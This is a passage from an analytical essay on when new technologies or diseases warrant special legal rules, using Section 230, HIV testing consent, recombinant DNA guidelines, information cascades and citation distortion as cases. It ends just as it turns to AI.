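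Wu thought the internet was exceptional compared with earlier communications systems because anyone could put up a website, whereas AT&T decided what its telephone network would carry and broadcasters decided what people could hear. He thought it was too early to say whether the internet was also exceptional in the longer history of governments and monopolies. American radio in the 1920s was also open to amateurs, but by the 1930s chains such as NBC increasingly controlled it, and in Germany the Nazis used radio for propaganda. The internet's method of splitting messages into packets stopped being exceptional because it worked well enough that telephone companies adopted it too.

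### What legislatures did

Legislators acted before the professors agreed. Hughes reports that California legislators introduced 258 internet-related bills in the 1999–2000 session, up from four in 1994. Most bills never become law, and many of these probably adapted familiar rules on contracts or fraud. The subject quickly became popular, but the number of bills doesn't measure how often existing law had failed.

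Goldman divides the American laws that singled out the internet into three waves. In the mid-1990s legislators protected it because they hoped it would avoid the faults of older media. Later they feared it and treated it more harshly than similar activity offline, for example by banning internet hunting. They then began to write rules for each new kind of service, such as age checks for social networks, that applied neither to other websites nor to offline businesses. Goldman thinks legislators usually adopt special treatment in a panic, though he does not object to it in principle.

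Alex Kozinski, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, and Josh Goldfoot, a government lawyer, argued in 2009 that most internet cases had needed no new rules and that the internet had flourished without a special legal code. Goldman replied in *Kozinski and Goldfoot on Cyberspace Exceptionalism and Internet Regulation* that it had flourished partly because of special laws, including limits on taxing it. He added that in 1996 many lawyers would have thought it illegal to copy and index websites without permission, so a policy of allowing only clearly legal inventions would have ruled out Google.

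Kozinski and Goldfoot were probably right about most cases, but that is limited evidence that existing law is enough. If 99 disputes out of 100 are ordinary frauds and broken contracts, existing law can handle those 99 and still fail in the one that decides whether search engines may operate.

### Section 230

The most important of the special laws is Section 230, and the case for it began when an existing rule clearly failed. American libel law holds a newspaper responsible for what it prints, but a bookshop only for what it knows or should know is in the books it sells. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all, which hardly anyone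 wanted.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. A service keeps this protection even if it removes material it finds objectionable. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply.

This remedy did much more than fix the failure. Congress could have protected services that moderate while still requiring them to act on complaints, roughly as it did for copyright in 1998. But in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 made AOL immune even after Kenneth Zeran had told it about fake advertisements that someone had posted there with his telephone number. The advertisements were for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran had received death threats and complained repeatedly.

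The judges feared that a service liable after each complaint would receive so many that it would delete whatever anyone complained about. This is another argument from scale, and a good one, since a company gains little from defending a stranger's post. But a company that isn't liable may also have little reason to help someone like Zeran. Kozinski and Goldfoot thought more liability would make services identify their users, and that this burden would be smaller than the harm anonymous wrongdoing does to its victims. Goldman asked for evidence of that, but his own view that Section 230 helped the internet succeed is also, as he says, a hypothesis. European law protects services that host other people's posts only if they act once they know of illegal material, and Europe still has many websites. But most of the largest platforms are American, and it is hard to separate the effect of Section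 230 from the effects of American investment and a huge home market.

Congress has since narrowed the exception. In 2018 it removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images posted without consent. This duty is close to the one the court refused to impose on AOL, but it covers only one kind of material.

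Courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms when they recommend material. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023. The following year a federal appeals court held that TikTok could be liable for recommending videos of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it, because the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have read the protection more broadly. In early 2026 a case against Meta and YouTube went to trial in Los Angeles, after the judge accepted that Section 230 does not cover every claim about addictive design.

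Section 230 was still in force on its thirtieth anniversary in February 2026, although senators from both parties had backed a bill to repeal it. Repeal would not necessarily bring back the rule that penalised Prodigy for moderating, since the Supreme Court has never endorsed that rule and judges could now decide differently. A large platform can screen posts automatically on a scale that Prodigy could not. But the owner of a small forum still cannot check every accusation members make against each other, and a single libel suit could close the forum.

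## Deciding when special rules should end: HIV

Section 230 has no expiry date, and Congress has debated repealing it without settling what would have to change first. American rules on HIV testing also lacked an expiry date or agreed conditions for repeal. States had good reasons for these rules in the 1980s. The main reason disappeared in 1996, but the last state with a special consent rule kept it until 2018.

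### A test without a treatment

In 1985 laboratories could detect antibodies to HIV, but doctors had nothing to offer an infected person who still felt well. About half of infected people would have no symptoms for up to ten years, so a positive result could mean a decade of waiting for a fatal illness. *Implied Consent for HIV testing in the United Kingdom* compares such a result to a positive test for Huntington's disease.

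A leaked result could also ruin someone's life. Sex between men was a crime in about half the states, and people with HIV feared losing their jobs, homes and insurance. As Bayer (1995) recounts in *AIDS, Ethics, and Activism*, gay leaders adopted the slogan "Don't take the test". The *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, questioned whether anyone could keep a list of names from employers and the government. It also questioned whether the test would help anyone, since men could practise safer sex without knowing their result.

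Many health officials disagreed, because they expected people who knew they were infected to be more careful. They needed those people to come forward for testing, so they saw privacy as a means of controlling the disease. In August 1985 the association of state health officials concluded that wider voluntary testing depended on keeping results confidential.

The nearest familiar case is syphilis, which also spreads through sex and carries a stigma. Stigma did not make HIV unique, since the legal scholar Scott Burris pointed out that cholera, tuberculosis and syphilis were all once "badges of vice and dissipation" (cited in Forman, 2011, *Global AIDS Funding and the Re-Emergence of AIDS ‘Exceptionalism’*). The lack of treatment was a better reason for special rules. Health officers who traced a syphilis patient's partner could offer penicillin, which cured the partner and stopped further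 infections, whereas they could offer the partner of someone with HIV only bad news and advice.

### What each rule was for

The special rules had different reasons behind them, which the encyclopedia entry *AIDS* helps to separate.

| Special rule | Main reason in the 1980s | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate written consent | A result could cost someone a job and led to no treatment | States dropped it over many years, the last in 2018 |
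| Counselling before the test | Patients faced terrible news, and changing behaviour was the only prevention | Federal guidance advised against requiring it in 2006 |
| Anonymous testing | People feared government lists | Some states still provide for it |
| No reporting of infections by name | People feared government lists | Every state reported names by 2008 |
| Little tracing of partners | Officials had no treatment to offer | Opposition faded around 1990 |

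The rules could end at different times. An effective drug removes much of the reason for long counselling, but an employer can still dismiss someone for having HIV. Some rules also had drawbacks from the start. For example, a clinic that tested people anonymously could not help health officers warn the partners of those who tested positive.

The exception was narrower than the word "exceptionalism" suggests. Doctors reported AIDS cases by name from early on, and this met little opposition because health departments had a good record of keeping such lists private. The fight was over reporting people who had the virus but were not yet ill, because there were far more of them and they had more to lose.

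### Treatment arrives

By 1990 doctors could prevent a pneumonia that killed many patients, and they believed that the drug AZT could delay AIDS in people without symptoms. Gay organisations began to recommend HIV testing. But in 1993 the Concorde trial found that people who started AZT before they had symptoms did not live longer. The pneumonia treatment did work, so there was still a medical reason to be tested.

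Bayer predicted in 1991 that people would come to see HIV exceptionalism as "a relic of the epidemic's first years". Forman calls this forecast "remarkably inaccurate" because disputes over exceptionalism spread around the world and lasted for decades. Bayer was right about the direction of change in American testing rules, but probably wrong about its speed.

The argument changed again in 1994, when a trial showed that AZT cut transmission from mother to child by two-thirds, from about 25 percent to about 8 percent. Identifying and treating 100 infected pregnant women would therefore prevent about 17 children from being infected. States already tested newborns for phenylketonuria without asking the parents. New York and Connecticut made HIV testing of newborns compulsory in the late 1990s, while the Institute of Medicine recommended routine testing of pregnant women with a right to refuse.

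Combinations of drugs transformed HIV treatment in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. Kevin De Cock, a doctor, had seen a patient whose infection went unnoticed through several clinic visits. In 1998 he and Anne Johnson wrote an article in favour of "normalisation", which meant treating HIV "more like other infectious diseases for which early diagnosis is essential". They did not propose abandoning informed consent or confidentiality, but they argued that a procedure meant to protect patients could now delay life-saving treatment.

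In September 2006 the CDC, the federal public health agency, recommended routine HIV screening for everyone aged 13 to 64. More than 250,000 Americans had HIV without knowing it. Under the recommended "opt-out" approach, staff tell patients they will be tested unless they refuse, and general consent to medical care covers the test.

The recommendation could not change state law. According to *Implementing Routine HIV Testing*, a survey of state laws from about that time, fourteen states required written consent and eleven required counselling before the test. New York ended written consent in 2014 "without the slightest public protest" (Bayer, Philbin and Remien, *The end of written informed consent for HIV testing*, 2017). That left only Nebraska, which repealed its 1994 consent requirement in February 2018, according to the law firm Baird Holm (*Nebraska LB 285 and Consent to HIV Testing*,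 2019).

### What happened when hospitals dropped the forms

San Francisco's public medical system stopped requiring a patient's signature for HIV tests in May 2006. In *Simplifying Consent for HIV Testing*, Zetola, Grijalva and colleagues (2008) compared the 40 months before the change with the 13 months after it. Testing was already rising slowly, so they extended the earlier trend and used it as the baseline. By June 2007 there were 4.38 more tests per 1,000 visits than expected from that trend (confidence interval 2.17 to 6.60), a 44 percent increase. New positive results rose from an average of 8.9 a month to 14.9.

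Other blood tests did not become more common over the same period. HIV testing also showed no clear upward trend at another San Francisco hospital, which had not changed its policy, although the researchers had no count of patient visits there and used laboratory requests instead.

The study's main weakness is that the hospitals abolished a separate laboratory form on the same day they stopped requiring patients' signatures, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Before then, the laboratory rejected 814 tests for incomplete consent documents, only about 5 percent of those ordered. Most of the increase must therefore have come from doctors ordering more tests, which they might have done even if patients still had to sign. The hospitals also introduced same-day tests in February 2007, though the researchers found that leaving out the departments most affected made little difference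 to the results.

The published figures are also not quite consistent. The paper lists 109 positive tests after the change, but an average of 14.9 new positives a month over thirteen months would total about 194. Perhaps the list covers fewer months.

Counting tests per visit also leaves out people who stay away from the hospital. If removing the form frightened off 31 percent of those who would otherwise have had a test, that loss would cancel the 44 percent gain. A loss that large is unlikely, but the study could miss a smaller one among people who distrust doctors.

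Results for a whole state avoid this problem. Wing (2009), in *Effects of written informed consent requirements on HIV testing rates*, studied New York, which simplified its consent procedure in June 2005. Wing estimated that 7 percent of the population had an HIV test within six months under the new procedure, compared with an estimated 5.3 percent under the old one. That is an increase of 31.4 percent (confidence interval 20.9 to 41.9), or about 328,000 extra tests. But New York kept requiring written consent for another nine years, so the study is better evidence against long consent procedures than against requiring a signature.

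New York City's public hospitals provide the best counterexample. They tested 92,000 patients in 2006, 63 percent more than in 2005, and positive results rose from 720 to 1,514. The Center for HIV Law and Policy notes in *Success of Streamlined HIV Testing Program* (2006) that patients still signed a one-page form. The New York Civil Liberties Union attributes the increase to more testing sites, rapid tests, and shorter counselling and consent procedures.

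This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the numbers come from the hospitals' own press release. It still shows that testing can rise sharply while patients continue to sign consent forms. In all three cases, the burden on staff probably mattered more than the signature. A state could have removed most of that burden in the late 1990s without deciding whether HIV was still exceptional.

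### The case for keeping some protection

New York still requires doctors to tell patients before testing them for HIV. CHLP's *Why Informed Consent Matters* (2024) opposes a bill that would let clinics rely on indirect notice, such as a sign. It argues that a patient in severe pain may not read a sign, and that transgender people and sex workers, who have high rates of infection, often have reason to distrust doctors.

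CHLP also says that nobody knows whether New Yorkers are refusing tests or doctors are failing to offer them, which is a good reason not to assume that spoken notice is the obstacle. But its evidence that unwanted testing drives people away is thin. The group cites an interview study that quotes a woman in southern Africa who accepted her diagnosis and then refused the drugs.

Asking takes very little time. In the Nebraska debate, an obstetrician described telling patients that a routine blood sample would be tested for hepatitis, syphilis and HIV, and asking if that was all right. Asking this way preserves most of what written consent protected. *Blood-borne virus testing in European emergency departments* reports that hospitals in Britain are moving towards implied consent, in which a patient who lets staff take blood is presumed to accept the test.

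Special status also brought money. Forman reports that international aid for HIV rose from $0.2 billion in 1990 to $5.1 billion in 2007. The number of people receiving HIV drugs in poorer countries rose from a few thousand in 2000 to about 5.2 million in 2010. Critics objected that AIDS money exceeded some countries' entire health budgets and drew staff away from other work. According to California Healthline's *AIDS FUNDING*, American doctors David Casarett and John Lantos made a similar complaint about special drug programmes in the United States, which they thought would "create growing injustice".

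Forman answers that governments can end an exception either by reducing AIDS funding to the level of other health problems or by raising funding for the others. She prefers the second, and gives the example of deaths in childbirth, which had been falling by less than 1 percent a year. Her argument shows that unequal funding is not by itself a reason for cuts, but it leaves open where the extra money would come from. A health minister with a fixed budget still has to choose between AIDS and other health problems.

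### Special treatment under ordinary law

Criminal law has also given HIV special treatment, usually in the form of punishment. HIV Justice Network's *The Irony of HIV Exceptionalism* (2026) reports that 83 countries have criminal laws specific to HIV. Between 2013 and 2026 the network, which campaigns against such laws, documented enforcement in 156 jurisdictions. Authorities used HIV-specific laws in 61 of them and general offences, such as assault, poisoning and attempted murder, in the other 95.

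Repealing a special law therefore may not end special treatment. Argentina replaced its HIV law in 2022 with one that campaigners praised, but people there can still be prosecuted under general criminal law. However, the network counts jurisdictions rather than cases, and its figures do not show how many of the 95 ever had a special law to repeal.

Someone who deliberately infects another person has done harm, whatever the disease, so prosecuting them under a general law is not necessarily special treatment of HIV. It becomes special treatment if prosecutors ignore similar conduct involving other infections, or if courts overestimate the danger of HIV. People whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable do not pass it on through sex, so a court that convicted one of them of endangering a sexual partner would be applying a general law using assumptions about HIV from 1985.

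These prosecutions also give people a reason to avoid the test, since many of the laws apply only to those who know they are infected. CHLP worries that police could learn the HIV status of someone injured during an arrest and use it to bring a more serious charge. As long as a test result can be used this way, there is a reason unrelated to treatment to ask permission before testing.

### Extending a rule to everyone

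The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross suggested that special rules for one disease may be the start of a change that all of medicine should make, rather than a sign that the disease is different. On this view, doctors who noticed that HIV tests required more explanation than other blood tests should have asked whether they were explaining the other tests badly.

Parts of the response to HIV did spread. AIDS activists won a role in designing drug trials and earlier access to experimental treatments, and patients with other diseases later made similar demands. General laws now cover much of what states once left to HIV laws. Baird Holm cites federal medical privacy rules as one reason Nebraska no longer needed special consent. The HIV Justice Network wants to go further and asks why confidentiality or protection from discrimination should depend on an HIV law at all.

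The requirement for separate written consent ended instead of being extended to other tests. Collecting a signature for every cholesterol test would have been a bad idea, since the studies suggest that paperwork discourages testing. Whether to extend or end a rule depends on the reason for it. Discrimination can follow many diagnoses, so protection against it belongs in general law, which can also cover the patients whom genetic privacy laws left out. Counselling before a test for an untreatable disease made sense for HIV in 1985 and still makes sense for Huntington's. If states had written the counselling rule for "untreatable disease" instead of "HIV", it would have stopped applying to HIV when treatment arrived and continued to protect people at risk of Huntington's.

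### Rules written to be relaxed

People debating new technologies often present a choice between regulating early and waiting for evidence. Chander (2017), in *Future-Proofing Law*, gives the example of connected household devices. Privacy groups wanted legal requirements, while IBM advised the American government to "wait and see". A third option, which biologists tried in the 1970s, is to start with a strict rule and relax it as evidence comes in.

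Scientists had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. The following year, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that would be strictest at the start and change as they learned more about the risks.

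The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A standing committee reviewed the rules.

Researchers then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found that the mice were far less likely to be infected this way than by the virus itself. The agency relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in the following years, until most experiments needed no special approval. The first major relaxation came within three years, while the last state to end special consent for HIV tests did so 22 years after effective treatment arrived.

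The comparison is a little unfair to the states. One agency could revise its guidelines without the approval of fifty legislatures, and it is easier to test infection in mice than to find out whether patients trust their doctors. Critics complained that the scientists who advised on relaxing the rules wanted to do the experiments. Still, the scientists did not rely only on the absence of accidents. A safe record under strict rules may mean either that there was never any danger or that the rules worked, and telling which requires testing the danger directly.

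### Writing an expiry condition

An expiry condition should name the fact that justifies the rule and the evidence that would show that this fact had changed. A state could have written in 1985 that its counselling requirement would lapse two years after its health department found that treatment substantially prolonged the lives of infected people without symptoms. If the department had waited for a trial that measured survival, the requirement would have stayed in force through the false hope about AZT and ended in about 1998.

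Rules based on fear of discrimination need a different condition for ending. Nobody can say when stigma has ended, so a legislature could base that condition on a yearly survey of how many people avoid the test because they fear others will learn the result. The survey has to begin when the rule does, to provide a baseline.

Any threshold also needs a reason. When Wisconsin legalised delivery robots on pavements in 2017, it limited them to 80 pounds. A legislator apparently chose that figure by doubling the weight of one company's robot, and Chander notes that a competitor's robot was too heavy to qualify. A limit based on the injury a robot could cause would be easier to defend, and easier to change if robots became better at avoiding people.

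Advocates who won a special rule should not decide alone whether the condition for ending it has been met, and neither should companies and researchers. Advocates may fear losing support if the rule ends. In *Rethinking Aspects of AIDS Policy*, Bayer (1995) describes the anger in 1993 when the National Research Council reported that AIDS in America was concentrated in certain places and marginalised groups. Many advocates feared that the public would stop paying for prevention if it no longer felt threatened. Companies and researchers can have the opposite interest, in declaring a danger over too soon.

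Legislators must also choose what happens if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause the rule ends unless they renew it, whereas under a review clause it continues unless they repeal it. Let p be the chance that the rule is still needed when the date arrives. Keeping it is better if

p × harm of ending it too early > (1 − p) × harm of keeping it too long.

If ending a special rule too early would do four times as much harm as keeping it too long, legislators should keep it as long as the probability that it is still needed, p, is above 20 percent. The balance for HIV consent forms shifted in 1996, because a late diagnosis could now shorten someone's life by years. A sunset clause would have forced legislators to consider that change, but it could also have ended useful protections because a legislature was busy or deadlocked.

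The conditions that justified special rules can also return. International funding for HIV is shrinking, and some patients may lose the drugs that made the old rules unnecessary. An expiry clause should therefore state what would bring a protection back, and it should depend on whether patients can get a treatment, not just on whether one exists.

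## Checking whether agreement is independent evidence

People who want to keep or remove a special rule often say that most experts agree with them. How strongly that agreement supports their position depends on how the experts reached it. If ten doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, he has ten independent opinions, but if nine of them only read the first doctor's notes, their agreement adds little to hers.

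### How a crowd locks on to a mistake

In an information cascade, people copy earlier judgements, so later agreement adds no new evidence. Economists worked out the standard model in 1992. Suppose people must say, one after another, whether a technology is exceptional, and that yes and no are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person's private research points to the right answer two times in three. Each can see what earlier people said, but not what their research showed. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

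The first person follows her own research. The second gives the same answer if his research agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If their answers differ, their research must have differed too, so the two cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. But if both said yes, the third person should say yes even if her own research says no. The first yes cancels her research, and the second is still some evidence for yes, though it may have come from a coin toss. The fourth person can work out that the third would have said yes in any case, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was. He and everyone after him say yes too, whatever their own research shows.

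If the right answer is yes, the chances for the first two people are:

- both say yes: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both say no: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- they differ, and the next two start again: 2/9

The crowd is therefore wrong with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 percent, compared with 33 percent for one person working alone. If eleven people decide separately and then vote, the majority is wrong only about 12 percent of the time. Adding people to the line hardly helps, because 95 percent of crowds have settled on an answer by the fourth person.

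A split vote among people who decided separately can be stronger evidence than unanimous agreement among people in the line. If a thousand people in the line all say yes, the odds that the answer is yes increase by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 2 from one person's research. A seven-to-four vote for yes among people who decided separately increases the odds by a factor of 8.

Each person in the line does best by copying, but this hurts later people, who could have learned from the research that earlier ones ignored. The agreement is also fragile. If someone publishes research that supports "no", the factor of 2.5 falls to 1.25, and the next person whose own research supports "no" will answer "no". In laboratory versions of the model, people often trust their own information more than they should, which ends some cascades and helps everyone who comes later.

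### Fear of dissenting

People in this model say what they think. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added the possibility that people hide their views. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. Some repeat it because they learned it from others, and some because they are afraid to disagree.

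Suppose two residents say that a chemical dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but says he agrees, because he doesn't want his neighbours to think him callous. A fourth hears all three and becomes alarmed, though she would have stayed calm if she had known about the third's doubts.

One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used preliminary results from animal tests to estimate that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear its message from many outlets within a short time. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental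 Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. By the end of the year the manufacturer had agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that doubters kept quiet because no official wants to seem careless about children's health. That is plausible, but they don't name anyone who privately disagreed, and the agency said publicly that the group had greatly exaggerated the risk. It is generally hard to show that people are hiding their opinions, since an observer sees only what they say.

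It is also unclear how much of the scare was a cascade. A huge audience saw the same broadcast, and by the two scholars' own definition, people who react separately to the same event are not in a cascade. But this makes little difference when weighing the evidence, because the number of worried parents added no support to the original estimate, whether they copied each other or all believed one programme.

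The danger may also have been real. The group's figures imply that between 20 and 26 million children were exposed, so even a risk of one in 250,000 would mean about 80 to 100 cancers. The article cites a United Nations panel that found no danger to people, but a footnote mentions two scientists who maintained that the case against Alar was based on solid science.

The scholars chose examples in which they thought the evidence was weak, and they say that a reader who disagrees about one of them can still accept the theory. But they also count the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking as availability cascades, so the term describes how a belief spreads and leaves open whether it is true. They admit that their own vivid stories influence readers through the same mental shortcut that drives these cascades.

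### A belief built by citation

The requirement to cite evidence is supposed to protect scientists against such effects. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, tested how well this works for one medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up inside patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected the 242 papers in a large medical database that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations between them.

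Ten papers mattered most because they reported relevant experiments. Four supported the claim, and six contained results that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these experiments. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six papers came from different laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

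Most of the amplification came from review articles. If a paper cites a review and the review cites an experiment, that makes a path from the paper to the experiment. By 2007 there were 220,553 such paths in favour of the claim, 777 times as many as in 1996, and 63 percent of them ran through a single review. Path counts grow explosively because each paper that cites a review gains all of that review's paths. Still, a reader who followed the references would have found a great many paths leading to a few experiments.

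Some statements also became firmer as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and another cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg also asked for 27 successful applications for government research money. Eight of the nine he obtained contained distortions of this kind, but that proportion may not be typical because he couldn't get the rest.

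In the cascade model, one published contrary study is enough to make people use their own judgement again. Here scientists had published six such papers, but the belief survived because hardly anyone cited them. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors cited both sides, five of the six contrary papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones.

The study measured belief and included no experiments on muscle. It covers only one claim, chosen by a researcher who works on muscle disease, so it cannot show how common the problem is. However, a colleague checked his reading of 17 percent of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

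The argument continued. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, put inflammation before degeneration. But the review *Autophagy and Tau Protein* still lists protein clumps that include beta amyloid among the hallmarks of the disease. Both could be right, because the clumps could be present without starting the damage.

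### Money for special problems

A belief can also last because institutions have reasons to keep studying it, as Suter says happened with genetic discrimination. She found no newspaper articles on the subject from before 1993 and more than 300 from later years. The coverage followed a 1992 study in which researchers contacted 1,119 genetics professionals, along with support groups, and received 29 usable replies describing 41 incidents.

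A larger survey in 1996 went to 27,700 people who were at risk of a genetic condition or had a child with one. Of the 917 who replied, 455 said they had suffered discrimination, which is about half of those who replied but less than 2 percent of those asked. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common discrimination was, because people with a grievance are more likely to reply, while some parents of sick children have no time for surveys. Journalists were so keen to find victims that they phoned legal scholars to ask for names.

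Scientists helped by making large promises. The editor of *Science* suggested that the Human Genome Project could help the homeless, since many of them were mentally ill. Legislators responded to the fears and hopes by passing genetic laws, which made more news and put the distinction between genetic and other information into statute. Suter makes a good case that each group encouraged the others, but she doesn't measure how much any group changed people's minds.

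Some of the money came from the genome project itself. In October 1988 its head, James Watson, told a reporter that he would set aside 3 to 5 percent of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social issues. When he said that the public was already worried, an official at the National Institutes of Health asked why he would draw more attention to those worries. Others feared that the programme would buy off critics. The geneticist Eric Lander said that the genome project was much more likely to distort bioethics than research in molecular biology.

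Lander's worry applies even if everyone is honest. Suppose that genetic tests and other medical tests cause problems equally often, and that any study of a test has a 30 percent chance of finding a problem. If a programme pays for 100 studies of genetic tests and nobody pays for studies of the others, journals will report about 30 problems with genetic tests and none with the rest. All the reports could be correct, but a reader who counted them would conclude that genetic tests were unusually dangerous.

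In *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, Juengst (1996) defends the programme, which he ran from 1990 to 1994. He concedes that genetic tests raise few new kinds of problem, but thinks they need special study because people tend to treat genes as fate and governments have a history of misusing genetics. Someone who accepts that genetics is no more troubling than other medicine could also conclude that every branch of medical research should have such a programme, as a national panel recommended.

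Juengst responds to the charge that funded scholars would be lenient towards their funder by saying that outside reviewers awarded the grants and the scholars chose their own questions. Several of these scholars criticised the project. He suggests watching for systematic differences between scholars with and without project funding. The programme even supported Murray's task force on insurance and the book in which Murray introduced the phrase "genetic exceptionalism".

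This answers the charge of buying opinions well, but Lander's objection less well. Juengst agrees that the programme could draw scholars away from more important subjects, and says only that this was not the geneticists' problem to solve. But such a shift is a problem for anyone who treats the size of the resulting literature as evidence. The programme was also not a sensible place to judge whether the genome project deserved its money.

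### When a promise becomes a duty

The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente studied how promises about technology turn into requirements. Scientists or companies promise that something will be possible, partly to attract support. Once a government or an industry accepts the promise, it becomes a target, and people ask how to pursue it rather than whether to. Those who hold back have to explain why they are willing to fall behind. Their rivals' spending then seems to confirm that the technology matters, although the rivals may also be spending because they fear falling behind.

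His best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers came to use the prediction as a timetable, because each assumed that its competitors would keep to it. The forecast probably came true partly because people believed it, although the doubling also had to be physically possible.

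Predictions of danger can also create duties. Suter sympathises with the scientists, who would have lost public trust by ignoring fears about genetics but risked confirming those fears by studying them. Legislators face a similar choice. After experts warn of a new threat, passing an unnecessary law usually does them less political harm than having to explain why they hadn't passed one.

### Agreement that nothing is new

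All of this can equally sustain a belief that a technology is ordinary. If the first two people in the line say no, everyone after them says no. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who worries about a chemical dump but pretends to be calm because a columnist who could damage her career has dismissed the danger. If enough people did the same, a society could ignore a grave risk. They add that a whole nation may come to believe its environment is clean just because the belief is common.

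Financial interests can also encourage agreement that a technology is ordinary. Insurers, who were among the few opponents of genetic privacy laws in the United States, stood to lose business information if legislators decided that genetic results were special. Countries that sold uranium benefited when the rules treated their mines as ordinary. There may also be too little research on the sceptical side, since few funders pay for research into problems with something they already consider routine.

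Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Even in the cascade model, the crowd is right 71 percent of the time. Someone who learns that an agreement is mostly copying should disregard how many people agree and look at whatever evidence remains. If that evidence is good, the belief is still well supported.

### Signs of independent agreement

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different methods. At the end of 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch estimated the energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, once from the electric repulsion between the two halves and again from the mass that disappears, and got about the same answer. Within weeks Frisch had detected the fragments in an experiment. A mistake in one of these methods was unlikely to be repeated in the others. By contrast, the four papers that supported the amyloid claim came from the same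 laboratory, and their chemical tests could not reliably tell beta amyloid from the protein it is made from.

Shared mistakes quickly reduce the value of numbers. If *n* people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r* with one another, then

effective number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If the errors of a hundred people have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average is only as accurate as that of about five independent people. Increasing the group to a million would not raise that number above five. A panel's organizer can keep the correlation down by asking members for their views privately before any discussion, which also removes some of the fear of dissenting, but this won't help much if the members have all read the same review article.

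Agreement is also weaker evidence when people gain by agreeing. Suppose a company would call its product revolutionary 90 percent of the time if it were and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Its announcement multiplies the odds that the product is revolutionary by only about 1.1. A rival might admit that the product is revolutionary 40 percent of the time if it were and 5 percent if it weren't, so the rival's admission multiplies the odds by 8. In a real case, Murray's task force rejected the view it had set out to support. Suter, who calls herself a "reformed" genetics exceptionalist, had also changed her mind.

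Interests are not always financial, however. Kuran and Sunstein point out that some people enjoy being widely disapproved of, especially if it makes them leaders of a group of dissenters. A person who attacks the majority is therefore not necessarily speaking against their own interest.

When two sides expect different results, forecasts can test their beliefs in a way that another article repeating those beliefs cannot. Supporters of gene therapy said in the mid-1980s that it would arrive soon, but some fifteen years later researchers were still struggling to make it work. Before scientists sequenced the human genome, they expected to find about 100,000 genes. When the count came out closer to 30,000, some of the project's leaders began to say publicly that genes explain less than people had thought.

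Someone who has thought a question through can usually say what would change their mind. A researcher who believed the amyloid claim might have said she would give it up if other laboratories examined dozens of patients and found almost nothing. Other laboratories did get that result, but most of the field never discussed it. When asked what would change their mind, people who have only absorbed a belief from others tend to name more people who share it. A thoughtful expert may also struggle to name a single decisive finding when the evidence is of many kinds.

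The nearest-case comparison tests the reasons for a claim directly, so it is useful even when nobody can reconstruct how people came to agree on the claim. Most of the reasons for treating genetic information as special failed this test, despite the news coverage and the laws in nearly every state. One reason that passed was that a DNA database can identify someone through distant relatives, and it would have passed even if only one person had noticed it.

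## Testing the claim on AI: ability, pace and spread

A claim that AI is unprecedented may be about what AI can do, how fast it is improving, or how quickly it is changing the way people live and work. The evidence differs for each, and people who disagree about AI are often looking at different evidence. The best-known argument that AI is ordinary is mainly about how quickly it spreads, and the fullest reply to that argument relies on a prediction about how fast AI will improve.

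### The case for calling AI normal

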